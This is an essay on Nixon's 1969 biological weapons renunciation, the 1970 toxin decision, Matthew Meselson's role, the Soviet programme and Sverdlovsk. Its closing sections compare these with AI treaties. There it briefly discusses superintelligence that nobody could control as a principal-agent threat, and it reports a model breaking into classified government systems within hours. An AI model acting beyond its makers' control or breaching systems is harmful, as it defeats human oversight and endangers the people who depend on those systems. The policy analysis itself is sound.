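Laird asked Kissinger for a review on 30 April 1969, the day Meselson testified to the Senate. He cannot have been responding to the testimony, which stayed secret until June. He expected criticism of the programmes to grow. Kissinger agreed to the review on 9 May, and the NSC ordered it later that month. Laird followed the work closely. That summer he wrote by hand to an assistant, "As you know I requested this study". The State Department's *Chemical and Biological Warfare; Geneva Protocol; Biological Weapons Convention* transcribes the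 note.

The National Security Council's order, *National Security Study Memorandum 59*, went to the State and Defense departments, the CIA, the arms control agency and the president's science adviser, and called for a range of alternatives. Several offices then argued for different policies.

- The Joint Chiefs of Staff wanted to expand the chemical programme and keep the biological one. The Soviet Union was working on both, they argued, and the United States should be able to reply without using nuclear weapons.
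- The President's Science Advisory Committee, a group of scientists from outside the government, argued that germ weapons were unpredictable, hard to store and slow to act. A country with nuclear weapons had little use for them.
- The Pentagon's Office of Systems Analysis largely agreed with the scientists. It recommended only the research needed for protection, such as work on antidotes and masks.

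Laird withdrew the Chiefs' paper, and several historians think the science advisers' paper persuaded him to. Tucker stresses the role of Meselson and other scientists on the committee's panel. The scientists influenced the decision most directly through this official committee, whose help Nixon acknowledged in his statement of 25 November.

The Pentagon was so late with its contribution that Kissinger had to extend the deadline. In a summary for the National Security Council, his staff found no "comprehensive or coherent national policy" on the weapons, so there was no settled doctrine to impede a new one. On 30 October Kissinger chaired a 90-minute meeting of officials to review the report. Meselson apparently did not attend, since he is not on the attendance list in the National Security Council's *NSC Review Group Meeting* (1969). The officials asked for seven changes. The revised version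 of 10 November, the Interdepartmental Political-Military Group's *US Policies on Chemical and Biological Warfare and Agents* (1969), opened with an instruction to keep chemical and biological weapons distinct.

Michael Guhin, who was at that table and handled the subject on Kissinger's staff, had heard Meselson's case at length at a conference that Meselson and the Harvard chemist Paul Doty chaired on 25 July. Joseph Slater, the president of the Salk Institute, which had co-sponsored the conference, sent Kissinger a summary in August along with a copy of Meselson's Senate testimony. The participants thought that biological weapons added nothing to the nuclear deterrent, but that a limited stock of chemical weapons in Europe might be reasonable. James Wiggins, a former ambassador to the United Nations, suggested that the United States unilaterally give up using, making, stockpiling and even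 researching biological weapons, and keep the right to answer a biological attack by other means. Three months after Slater's letter reached the White House, Nixon made nearly the same decision, though he kept defensive research.

Despite the close resemblance, Nixon's advisers may not have got the idea from the conference. Laird was telling his own staff that summer to treat the two programmes separately.

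### Did the Joint Chiefs want to keep the weapons?

In some accounts, Laird met the Joint Chiefs twice a week during 1969 and found that none of them opposed ending the biological programme, as long as they could keep defensive research and the chemical arsenal. David Goldman's *The Generals and the Germs* (2009), a study of the Army leadership's response to the review, however, says the generals argued to keep the programme. Time's *Defense* likewise reported at the time that Nixon had "rebuffed the generals' argument".

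The records support Goldman's account of the Chiefs' official position. Kissinger's paper of 17 November offered Nixon four choices: keep a full capability, keep only germs that disable, keep research for both attack and defence, or keep research for defence alone, with enough offensive work to avoid technological surprise. He told Nixon that every agency except the Joint Chiefs supported the last. The next day their chairman, General Earle Wheeler, told the NSC that the Chiefs believed the country "must retain our present stockpile" and the option of producing more. He said Pine Bluff could start production in 30 days, but reopening it after a closure would take two or three years.

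But Wheeler did not fight hard. After DuBridge, the president's science adviser, questioned whether germs were useful for retaliation, Wheeler said that the Chiefs cared less about biological weapons than chemical ones, and that he would like a minimal research programme directed at defence. Almost everyone else in the room wanted something similar. Laird may therefore have been right to remember the Chiefs as privately unenthusiastic, even though they defended the weapons on paper and at the start of the meeting. Meselson told Statecraft that the Chiefs would probably object to a ban on fly swatters, because they dislike the precedent set by giving up anything.

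Wheeler's figures also show that Nixon was being asked to give up little. The stockpiles came to "pounds, not tons", and the agents and their delivery systems cost $7 million a year. *Biological warfare*, a discussion of the programme's history in Issues in Science and Technology, describes the programme as having just come to fruition after 25 years of effort. Both accounts can be true, because a programme may have solved its technical problems and still have few weapons and few supporters.

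### What Nixon wanted from the decision

Nixon opened the meeting of 18 November by calling the weapons a "difficult and unpleasant subject about which we have little real knowledge". After Laird complained that the report contained no plan for dealing with Congress and the public, Nixon said, "The public relations aspect is very important." He wanted a positive statement, timed for the Monday papers, that would present the decision as an example of the right leadership and show that he had national security in mind. He also thought moving some research to the health department would get the government the information it needed, and added, "That relaxes the scientists."

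So the scientists mattered to Nixon partly because he wanted their approval. After the announcement, Guhin prepared a list for Nixon of the scholars, former officials and others, including Meselson, who had written or telephoned to express their approval.

Nixon could treat the renunciation as a public relations success only because most of his advisers thought it was safe, so his wish for good publicity does not show that the military arguments were a pretence. Laird said that biological weapons had no deterrent value. DuBridge said that an attack might take two weeks to show its effects and a reply another two, and that nobody knew how the disease would spread. Both points resemble what Meselson had told the Senate in April.

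However, Meselson's best-known argument, that the United States risked showing poor countries how to make a cheap weapon of mass destruction, does not appear in the minutes of the meeting or in the reasons that Mauroni reprints from Kissinger's paper on biological warfare. Officials may well have known the argument, since Han Swyter, a former Defense Department adviser, had made it at the National Academy of Sciences only a month before. But the discussion in front of Nixon, who heard mainly that the weapons were of little use, does not support Wright's suggestion that the argument was possibly decisive.

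Meselson telephoned Kissinger on the evening of the announcement and asked whether his September paper on the Geneva Protocol had helped. Kissinger said it had, because it showed people inside and outside the government working together. He added, according to the White House notes of the call, "We did it quietly which made it hard to mobilize objection." Kissinger was being polite to a man who had just been praising the decision to reporters. Even if he meant what he said, he was crediting Meselson more with making the decision look respectable than with changing anyone's mind.

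### The toxin decision

The announcement left out toxins, and by December the New York Times was reporting a quarrel within the government over whether they counted as chemical or biological. On 31 December Kissinger ordered a new study. The officials who met to discuss it on 29 January 1970 had trouble with the basics. Kissinger asked what a toxin was, how it differed from nerve gas, and how disease was defined. The United States had less than 15 pounds of lethal toxins and 100 pounds of disabling ones, all for research.

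The study offered three policies. Meselson later told Statecraft who had supported each.

| Policy on toxins | Supporters, as Meselson remembers them |
|---|---|
| Keep the right to develop, make and stockpile them all | Joint Chiefs |
| Keep that right for toxins that chemists synthesize, but limit those made with bacteria to defensive research | Laird and Kissinger |
| Allow only defensive research, however the toxins are made | State Department |

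In January, Meselson sent Kissinger his paper *What Policy for Toxins?*, which argued that the government should base its policy on what it wanted to achieve, not on a technical definition. Toxins were worse than nerve gas for almost every military purpose. Nerve gas acts fast and passes through the skin, so it forces enemy troops into clumsy suits, whereas a mask alone protects them against toxins. A more poisonous toxin would save some weight in shipping, but this mattered little because armies already moved thousands of tons of ordinary munitions a day in Vietnam. A country without nuclear weapons might see toxins as a cheap way to kill whole populations. The United States also could not open Fort Detrick to outsiders or convert Pine Bluff to peaceful work if it kept a secret toxin programme there.

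The toxin paper also has a section on "maintaining the authority and credibility of the President", which quotes a Washington Post editorial of 9 January: "He can scarcely have renounced typhoid only to embrace botulism." Meselson warned that a toxin programme would deprive Nixon of the initiative he had won and make cynics of people who would otherwise support him.

As Meselson tells it, Nixon and Kissinger were in Key Biscayne, Florida, when the president had to choose, and they could not find this paper. Kissinger telephoned Meselson, who was out at dinner, and then Doty, who could not find his copy either. At about half past ten or eleven, Kissinger called Doty again to say that they had found the paper and that Nixon had decided to give up toxins however they were made. Kissinger later told Meselson that only the section on credibility had mattered to the president, and that nobody cared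 about toxins anyway. The White House announced the decision on 14 February.

If this is right, a page by an outside scientist led Nixon to reject the middle policy that Kissinger had recommended. This episode comes closest to showing that Meselson personally changed a decision. But the evidence for what happened that night is mostly Meselson's memory, decades later, of what Kissinger and Doty told him.

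Other evidence supports some of this account. Nixon's schedule for the day, which Statecraft's interviewer had, shows a short conversation with Kissinger before 6:45 and then a film, so a late decision was possible. Kissinger thanked Meselson for the paper on 27 January and passed it to his staff. On 9 February, Guhin gave Kissinger an outline for a meeting with Meselson two days later. It listed the president's credibility as one of three tests.

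In the interview Meselson also remembered the editorial as asking how the president could renounce nerve gas only to accept botulism, but Nixon had not renounced nerve gas. He recalled that the British wanted to keep toxins out of the treaty, although he wrote in the 1970 paper that Britain was willing to add them. These slips do not change the main story, but they are a reason not to rely much on the exact words he attributes to Kissinger.

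The worry about credibility also did not begin with Meselson. An interdepartmental paper of 21 January, finished a day before his revised version, warned that the middle policy would prolong the dispute over loopholes in Nixon's renunciation. At the meeting on 29 January, Kissinger asked whether keeping every option would in effect nullify the president's decision on germs. Frank Shakespeare, who ran the government's information agency, thought it would, and expected the middle policy to cause a vast public relations problem too. Wright notes that members of Congress were also complaining about the omission. Meselson may have made the argument most sharply and at the right moment, but Nixon would have encountered it without him.

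Choosing the wider renunciation over the middle policy made little immediate difference. Nobody could yet make toxins in quantity without bacteria, so either policy would have stopped production for the time being. The wider renunciation mattered more for the future, when chemists would be able to synthesize toxins. It also brought American policy into line with the treaty that followed.

### Timing, luck and friendship

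The petition that scientists took to President Johnson in 1967 changed no policy, but much the same arguments succeeded two years later. The weapons were no less useful by then, but the country had a new president with no record to defend on the subject, a secretary of defense who wanted a review, and a Congress that had begun to cut the funding. The demand had also changed. The petition had tied germ weapons to the herbicides and tear gas that Johnson was using in Vietnam. By 1969 a president could give up germ weapons and still use those chemicals in the war.

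Nixon would probably have renounced biological weapons in some form without Meselson. His defense secretary, Melvin Laird, wanted him to, almost every agency agreed, and the Joint Chiefs barely resisted. It is less clear that Nixon would have done so without any scientists' involvement. Laird overruled his own generals on a technical question, and the science advisers gave him grounds to do so. Meselson had also spent six years making the case against the weapons to officials, senators and reporters, so some of the opinions that look independent in the 1969 papers may have come from him, though nobody can now tell which.

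Meselson himself is cautious about how much the scientists' advocacy mattered. "You can't really be sure why things happen in the world," he told Statecraft, before saying that his existing friendship with Kissinger mattered most. The friendship probably mattered less to the 1969 decision than to the one on toxins, since in 1969 the scientists already had an official route through the advisory committee. During the toxin decision, Kissinger was looking for a particular paper late at night and knew to call Meselson.

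Luck helped too. Kissinger told Meselson that he had passed *The Andromeda Strain* on to Nixon and that it had made a big impression. But Kissinger's thank-you letter for the book dates only from June, so the novel cannot have started the review. Doty had played a part as early as 1963, when he put Meselson forward for the arms control agency. Meselson took the job because his laboratory was running well without him, a friend had a beautiful house in Georgetown, and he thought he might meet a nice lady.

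## Where AI differs from biological weapons

Nixon gave up a weapon that most of his advisers thought was nearly useless. Few people in government think that about AI. Talking to Max Tegmark for the Future of Life Institute, Meselson said that treaties on "war between robots" might be very much harder to get, though he added that he had not thought about it and did not know enough to have an opinion.

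How much harder an AI treaty would be than one on biological weapons depends on what it would ban. Campaigners want separate bans on lethal autonomous weapons and superintelligence. The comparison with biological weapons is weakest for military AI in general, a much wider category that includes software for sorting intelligence, planning supplies and breaking into computers.

### Military and commercial value

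Meselson told Tegmark that biological and chemical weapons "really didn't have a lot of boosters". He said that an American officer who worked on these weapons could rise no higher than colonel, with a few exceptions left over from the First World War, while the artillery and infantry produced plenty of generals. He knew autonomous weapons had stronger support. The armed forces and DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, were very interested in them, and he was not sure anyone could stop them.

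The commercial gap is even wider. In 1969 the American biological agents and their delivery systems cost $7 million a year. The news agency Xinhua reported in *Nvidia's Q3 revenue surges 103 pct as AI demand drives growth* (2026) that Nvidia, which designs most of the advanced chips used for AI, took in $115.8 billion in a single quarter. Anthropic had revenue of $17 billion in the third quarter of 2026 and about $895 billion in future spending commitments, according to Fortune's *Anthropic's growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter* (2026). A treaty on armed drones would leave most of this business unaffected, but a ban on superintelligence would threaten much more of it because the leading companies are openly trying to build superintelligence.

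Some military uses of AI have already proved effective. Miotti quotes General Joshua Rudd, the head of the National Security Agency, as saying that Anthropic's Mythos model broke into almost all of the government's classified systems within hours. Nixon had no comparable evidence that anthrax was useful. Meselson thought cyberwarfare, like germ warfare, might blur the line between war and peace, but germ weapons were easy to give up because their military value was unproven.

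Meselson's argument against cheap weapons works better for small autonomous weapons than for large ones. Tegmark told him that people praise small autonomous weapons for being cheap, which was Meselson's reason for not wanting a weapon to exist. Meselson agreed that the cases were similar and added that a terrorist could do great harm with even one autonomous weapon. A great power has little to gain from a tiny armed drone that any militia could copy, but an autonomous submarine, which only a rich country can build, would add to that country's lead. Companies in several countries also already sell armed drones, so American restraint would withhold much less know-how than it might have with biological weapons.

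For superintelligence, the corresponding argument is that no country gains from a system it cannot control. Miotti calls superintelligence the ultimate "principal-agent problem", meaning that whoever builds it would depend on an agent with its own aims. The argument is sound if nobody can control such a system, but that is disputed. In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) set out a draft treaty for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, a nonprofit that expects superintelligence built with current methods to be disastrous. Even they accept that a superintelligence that obeyed its makers might give them unrivalled economic, military or technological power.

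In 1969 the science advisers and the Pentagon's own analysts agreed that germs were unpredictable, but AI researchers have no such agreement about AI. Scher and colleagues cite a 2023 survey in which 38% of respondents put the chance of an extremely bad outcome, such as human extinction, at 10% or more if AI outperformed humans at everything. They think a 10% chance is more than enough to justify a ban. But a government that accepted the figure might still race if it expected a rival to build the system anyway, and Elon Musk has given roughly that reason for taking part in the race. The United States could give up germ weapons on its own and lose almost nothing, but Scher and colleagues estimate that if it alone paused AI, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in about six months.

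### Where to draw the line

Meselson also thought that biological weapons were a break from earlier weapons. Fists, stones, arrows and bullets all work by striking a blow, unlike disease and poison. Drones that fire bullets also work this way, even if they pick their own targets, so there is no obvious place for a ban to start. Tegmark conceded that this made the line harder to draw.

AI's lack of a clear boundary is a weaker objection than it seems, because Meselson put nuclear weapons on the same continuum as the fist, and governments have still managed to restrict them. *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance* (Vermeer, 2024), a RAND study, counts only ten countries that have acquired nuclear weapons out of dozens that could have. The boundary of biological weapons was not perfectly clear either. Toxins could be classed as biological or chemical weapons until Nixon decided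 how to treat them.

An "AI weapon" is harder to define than a biological weapon. An army might use the same image-recognition program to sort photographs, steer an ambulance or aim a gun. The BWC deals with a similar overlap by allowing germs for peaceful purposes, but armies have few uses for germs apart from weapons and defence against them, while they can use AI for almost everything they do. A treaty against all military AI would therefore have to cover ordinary office software, so narrower bans are more promising.

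Even a narrow ban on autonomous weapons faces a problem that a ban on biological weapons does not. Whether a person approves each attack can depend on a software setting, so the same drone might comply with a treaty one day and violate it the next. Vermeer found that governments have far more trouble controlling things that are not physical, and that effective controls tend to focus on physical things. This favours the size limit that Tegmark's guests discussed in 2019, since an inspector can measure a drone but cannot see whether a person decides when it fires.

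Superintelligence raises the opposite problem. Its definition is fairly clear, but nobody can apply it to a system that does not exist yet, and waiting until one does would defeat the purpose. Scher and colleagues would therefore regulate the amount of computing that goes into training a model, which they measure in arithmetic operations:

| Operations used in training | Rule in the 2025 draft |
|---|---|
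| More than 10²⁴ | Prohibited |
| 10²² to 10²⁴ | Allowed with approval and monitoring |
| Less than 10²² | No restriction |

These limits would cover many AI systems besides superintelligence. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model that was already public when Scher and colleagues wrote, took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train. They admit that nobody knows how much computing is dangerous, and they chose low figures out of caution. People could keep using existing models, and companies could still develop special-purpose systems such as self-driving cars.

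The limits would also become less effective over time, because researchers keep getting the same ability from less computing. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the computing required falls threefold each year. At that rate, in a little over four years, a model that takes 10²⁴ operations today would take 10²², the level at which monitoring stops. Ho and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimate a yearly gain of about sixfold, which would shorten that to about two and a half years.

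For this reason the 2025 draft also bans research that leads towards superintelligence or that would make the treaty harder to verify. Meselson never asked for as much, and the BWC does not ban research. Britain had wanted a research ban, but the United States and the Soviet Union removed it, according to *The Biological Weapons Program of the Soviet Union*, 2014 testimony by Leitenberg, a University of Maryland scholar who co-wrote a history of the programme. AI researchers who support the draft would be asking their colleagues to stop work that is neither secret nor intended for war.

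### Who can stop the work

Meselson's campaign had to persuade one president, who could close a government-owned programme. But the most advanced AI is built by private companies in several countries, and these companies have customers. Scher and colleagues expect that without a treaty, one of these companies will build the first superintelligence, perhaps with government help, leaving between one and ten people in control of it.

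Governments do have some power over companies. According to Miotti, after Anthropic released Fable 5, a scaled-back version of Mythos, the Trump administration used export controls to bar foreigners from both models, and the company had to disable them. Governments could also act through the supply chain. One firm in Taiwan, TSMC, makes almost all of the most advanced AI chips, and one Dutch firm, ASML, builds the machines needed to make them. A president could do a lot to slow AI companies, probably more than Meselson's example suggests. But the order over Fable 5 restricted who could use a finished model, and by November Anthropic had released a successor, announced in *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). An American president also cannot close a Chinese company without Beijing's cooperation.

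Private industry complicated the BWC too. In 1991 the treaty's members set up an expert group to look for ways to verify compliance, and in 2001 the United States rejected the protocol that eventually resulted. *Governing dual-use technologies* (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, 2024), which compares arms control agreements with possible agreements on AI, gives two reasons for the rejection. The American ambassador, Donald Mahley, said that a violator could still hide significant work at sites that nobody had to declare. The US government also worried about companies' secrets.

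Meselson blames the drug industry's trade association. He told Statecraft that it assumed factory visits would be bad for its members and, as far as he knows, never asked a single chief executive. Over lunch after the talks had collapsed, Roy Vagelos, who had run the drug company Merck, told him that Merck would have welcomed inspectors. Vagelos said that Merck would sue any competitor who copied its production methods, and that the price of a drug had little to do with the cost of making it.

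However, Vagelos would not have let inspectors into the research laboratories, where the company kept its valuable secrets. His answer is therefore less encouraging for AI. Under the 2025 draft, inspectors would have to check that companies were not training models with new methods, which are among the things AI companies most want to hide from one another.

### The Soviet programme

The Soviet Union signed the BWC in April 1972. Leitenberg writes that its Central Committee had approved a massive expansion of the country's biological weapons programme at the end of 1971. The programme grew to include 40 to 50 research, development and production sites, and a test range on an island in the Aral Sea. Seven or eight factories were kept ready to produce thousands of tons of agents within a year if the leadership expected a major war with the United States. Biopreparat, a nominally civilian organization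 within the programme, employed more than 50,000 people, according to Wasil and colleagues.

They also write that the Soviet Union prepared some agents for intercontinental missiles. Leitenberg found no evidence of such a warhead. He thinks the weapons were for use against Europe and China, since the bombers meant to carry them could reach no part of the United States except Alaska. His account is probably better, because he worked from Soviet documents and interviews with officials and had considered the missile reports.

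The American example did not persuade Moscow to follow it. The FBI and the Army also undermined the example after Nixon's announcement by using a double agent, until 1971, to tell the Soviets that the United States was secretly continuing its programme. Leitenberg concluded from his interviews that the deception did not affect the Soviet decision. Still, it shows why a rival may not believe an honest renunciation that it cannot check. Scher and colleagues expect the same distrust over AI, with China and the United States each assuming that the other is hiding chips.

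Meselson told Tegmark that a government will hesitate to cheat if a single discovered violation would have serious consequences for it. In the second part of the interview, the Future of Life Institute's *Anthrax, Agent Orange, and Yellow Rain* (2019), he added that a right to inspect is worth having even if nobody uses it, because a government tempted to cheat knows the other side might inspect.

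The Soviet case is a poor test of that argument, because the BWC gave nobody a workable right to inspect, but it does cast doubt on whether the penalty would be imposed. The director of a Soviet weapons laboratory defected to Britain in October 1989, and his account left little doubt that the Soviet Union had a biological weapons programme. Between May 1990 and July 1991, American and British leaders and officials pressed the Soviet government as many as fifteen times to close it. Mikhail Gorbachev knew about the programme and denied it to President Bush and Margaret Thatcher, who kept dealing with him because they had larger matters to settle, including German reunification. Boris Yeltsin admitted the programme in 1992 and promised to end it. Russia then agreed to open its military laboratories but let the talks on visits fail, and three of the laboratories were still closed to outsiders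 when Leitenberg testified in 2014.

### Meselson and the anthrax at Sverdlovsk

The first strong sign of the programme came from an accident, and Meselson misjudged it for years. In April and May 1979, dozens of people died of anthrax in Sverdlovsk, a city in the Urals. Soviet officials blamed meat from sick animals. According to the National Security Archive, which publishes declassified documents, American intelligence analysts quickly dismissed this explanation and suspected that spores had escaped from a military laboratory.

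The CIA asked Meselson to join a small group studying the outbreak. The group judged it "probable" that the victims had breathed in the spores, but he was not convinced. According to textbooks, people who inhale anthrax fall ill within about a week, yet new patients had appeared for six weeks. He reasoned that a cloud would pass in hours, whereas bad meat could sit in a refrigerator and infect people later. He also noticed that four villages with sick animals lay in a straight line. In Statecraft's *How to Catch a Lab Leak*, he recalls thinking that a highway might explain this.

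In August 1986 Meselson went to Moscow to question doctors who had worked on the outbreak. They traced all 96 cases, 64 of them fatal, to one 29-ton batch of contaminated animal feed. He showed some caution in his draft memorandum, *Discussions in Moscow Regarding Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak* (1986). He wrote "(how?)" next to an estimate of the number of people who had eaten the meat, and he planned to bring in medical specialists because he was not one. In 1988 three Soviet doctors presented their case in the United States, and Meselson called it "plausible and consistent with what is known from previous outbreaks" in *The Biological Weapons Convention and the Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1988). The Federation of American Scientists published the article with an introductory editorial that called the American evidence "largely discredited".

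Some people accused Meselson of being a Soviet apologist. He told Statecraft that his article had only recorded what the Russians told him, and that he should have made clear he did not necessarily believe it. That description is generous, because "plausible" was his own verdict. The interviewer also quoted his 1989 testimony to Congress that, to the best of his knowledge, no country had stockpiles of biological weapons. According to Leitenberg, the Soviet Union had stockpiles and apparently did not begin destroying them until late that year.

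Meselson kept asking to see the city, and after the Soviet Union collapsed he led investigations there in 1992 and 1993, according to the Meselson Archive's *Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979*. His wife Jeanne Guillemin, a medical anthropologist, had a list of 68 people who had died. She went door to door asking the families where each victim had worked and whether it was by day or by night. The victims had lived all over the southern part of the city, but when the team mapped where they had probably been during the day, nearly all the points fell in a narrow band that started at the military laboratory. Livestock had died farther along the same line. Weather records showed that the wind had blown steadily in that direction on only one day.

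In *The Sverdlovsk Anthrax Outbreak of 1979* (1994), Meselson, Guillemin and colleagues concluded that the spores had come from the laboratory. One of their co-authors, Olga Yampolskaya, was among the doctors who had told Meselson in 1986 that meat had caused the outbreak. If the cloud of spores passed on a single day, some victims must have fallen ill weeks after inhaling them, so the textbook incubation period Meselson had relied on was wrong.

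In the New York Times column *Method & Madness; Armed With Integrity*, Wade (1994) judged that Meselson had been "not so right" about Sverdlovsk but credited him with eventually reversing his conclusion. Wade also recalled an earlier dispute, in which the Reagan administration accused Soviet-backed forces in Southeast Asia of spreading a toxin called yellow rain and Meselson helped show that the samples were bee droppings. That success may have made him readier to doubt the government again. He had also worked hard for the BWC and may not have wanted to find that a major member was violating it, although the reason he gave for his doubts was technical.

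Meselson made this mistake despite his expertise, and his knowledge of the textbook incubation period led him into it. He corrected it by going to Sverdlovsk and collecting evidence that the Soviet authorities had not selected. Outside experts who assess an AI company's models from what its staff tell them are in much the same position as Meselson was in Moscow in 1986.

### Inspecting for superintelligence

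Scher and colleagues centre their draft on verification to try to avoid the BWC's weakness. The United States and China would lead a coalition to monitor AI chips. Its intelligence and police agencies would find existing chips through sales records, electricity use and informers, and would track new ones from the factory. Anyone with more computing power than 16 Nvidia H100 chips (about $500,000 worth in 2025) would have to keep it in a monitored facility. Inspectors would at first need continual physical access. They would also interview researchers, since perhaps only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the skills for the forbidden work.

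Training a leading AI model should be easier to detect than growing dangerous germs. A makeshift laboratory can grow the germs, whereas the training takes thousands of expensive chips and as much power as a small city. Miotti notes that the Federation of American Scientists used free satellite images to follow the construction of a large data centre in the United Arab Emirates. Monitoring data centres would do little to enforce a ban on autonomous weapons, however, because a small drone does not need one to choose a target.

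The draft acknowledges that governments do not yet have the political will for such a treaty and suggests starting with smaller steps to build confidence. But Meselson told Statecraft that a verification system that critics could show to be useless might do more harm than good, because it would advertise how easy it was to cheat.

Meselson's rule that finding one violation is enough would also be harder to rely on for AI. It came from nuclear treaties, where negotiators accepted that a country might hide a few missiles because a few would not change much. The Soviet Union hid an entire germ programme for almost two decades, but the United States still had its nuclear deterrent. If the supporters of a superintelligence ban are right about the danger, a single hidden project could cause the catastrophe the ban is meant to prevent, so inspectors would have to find it before it succeeded.
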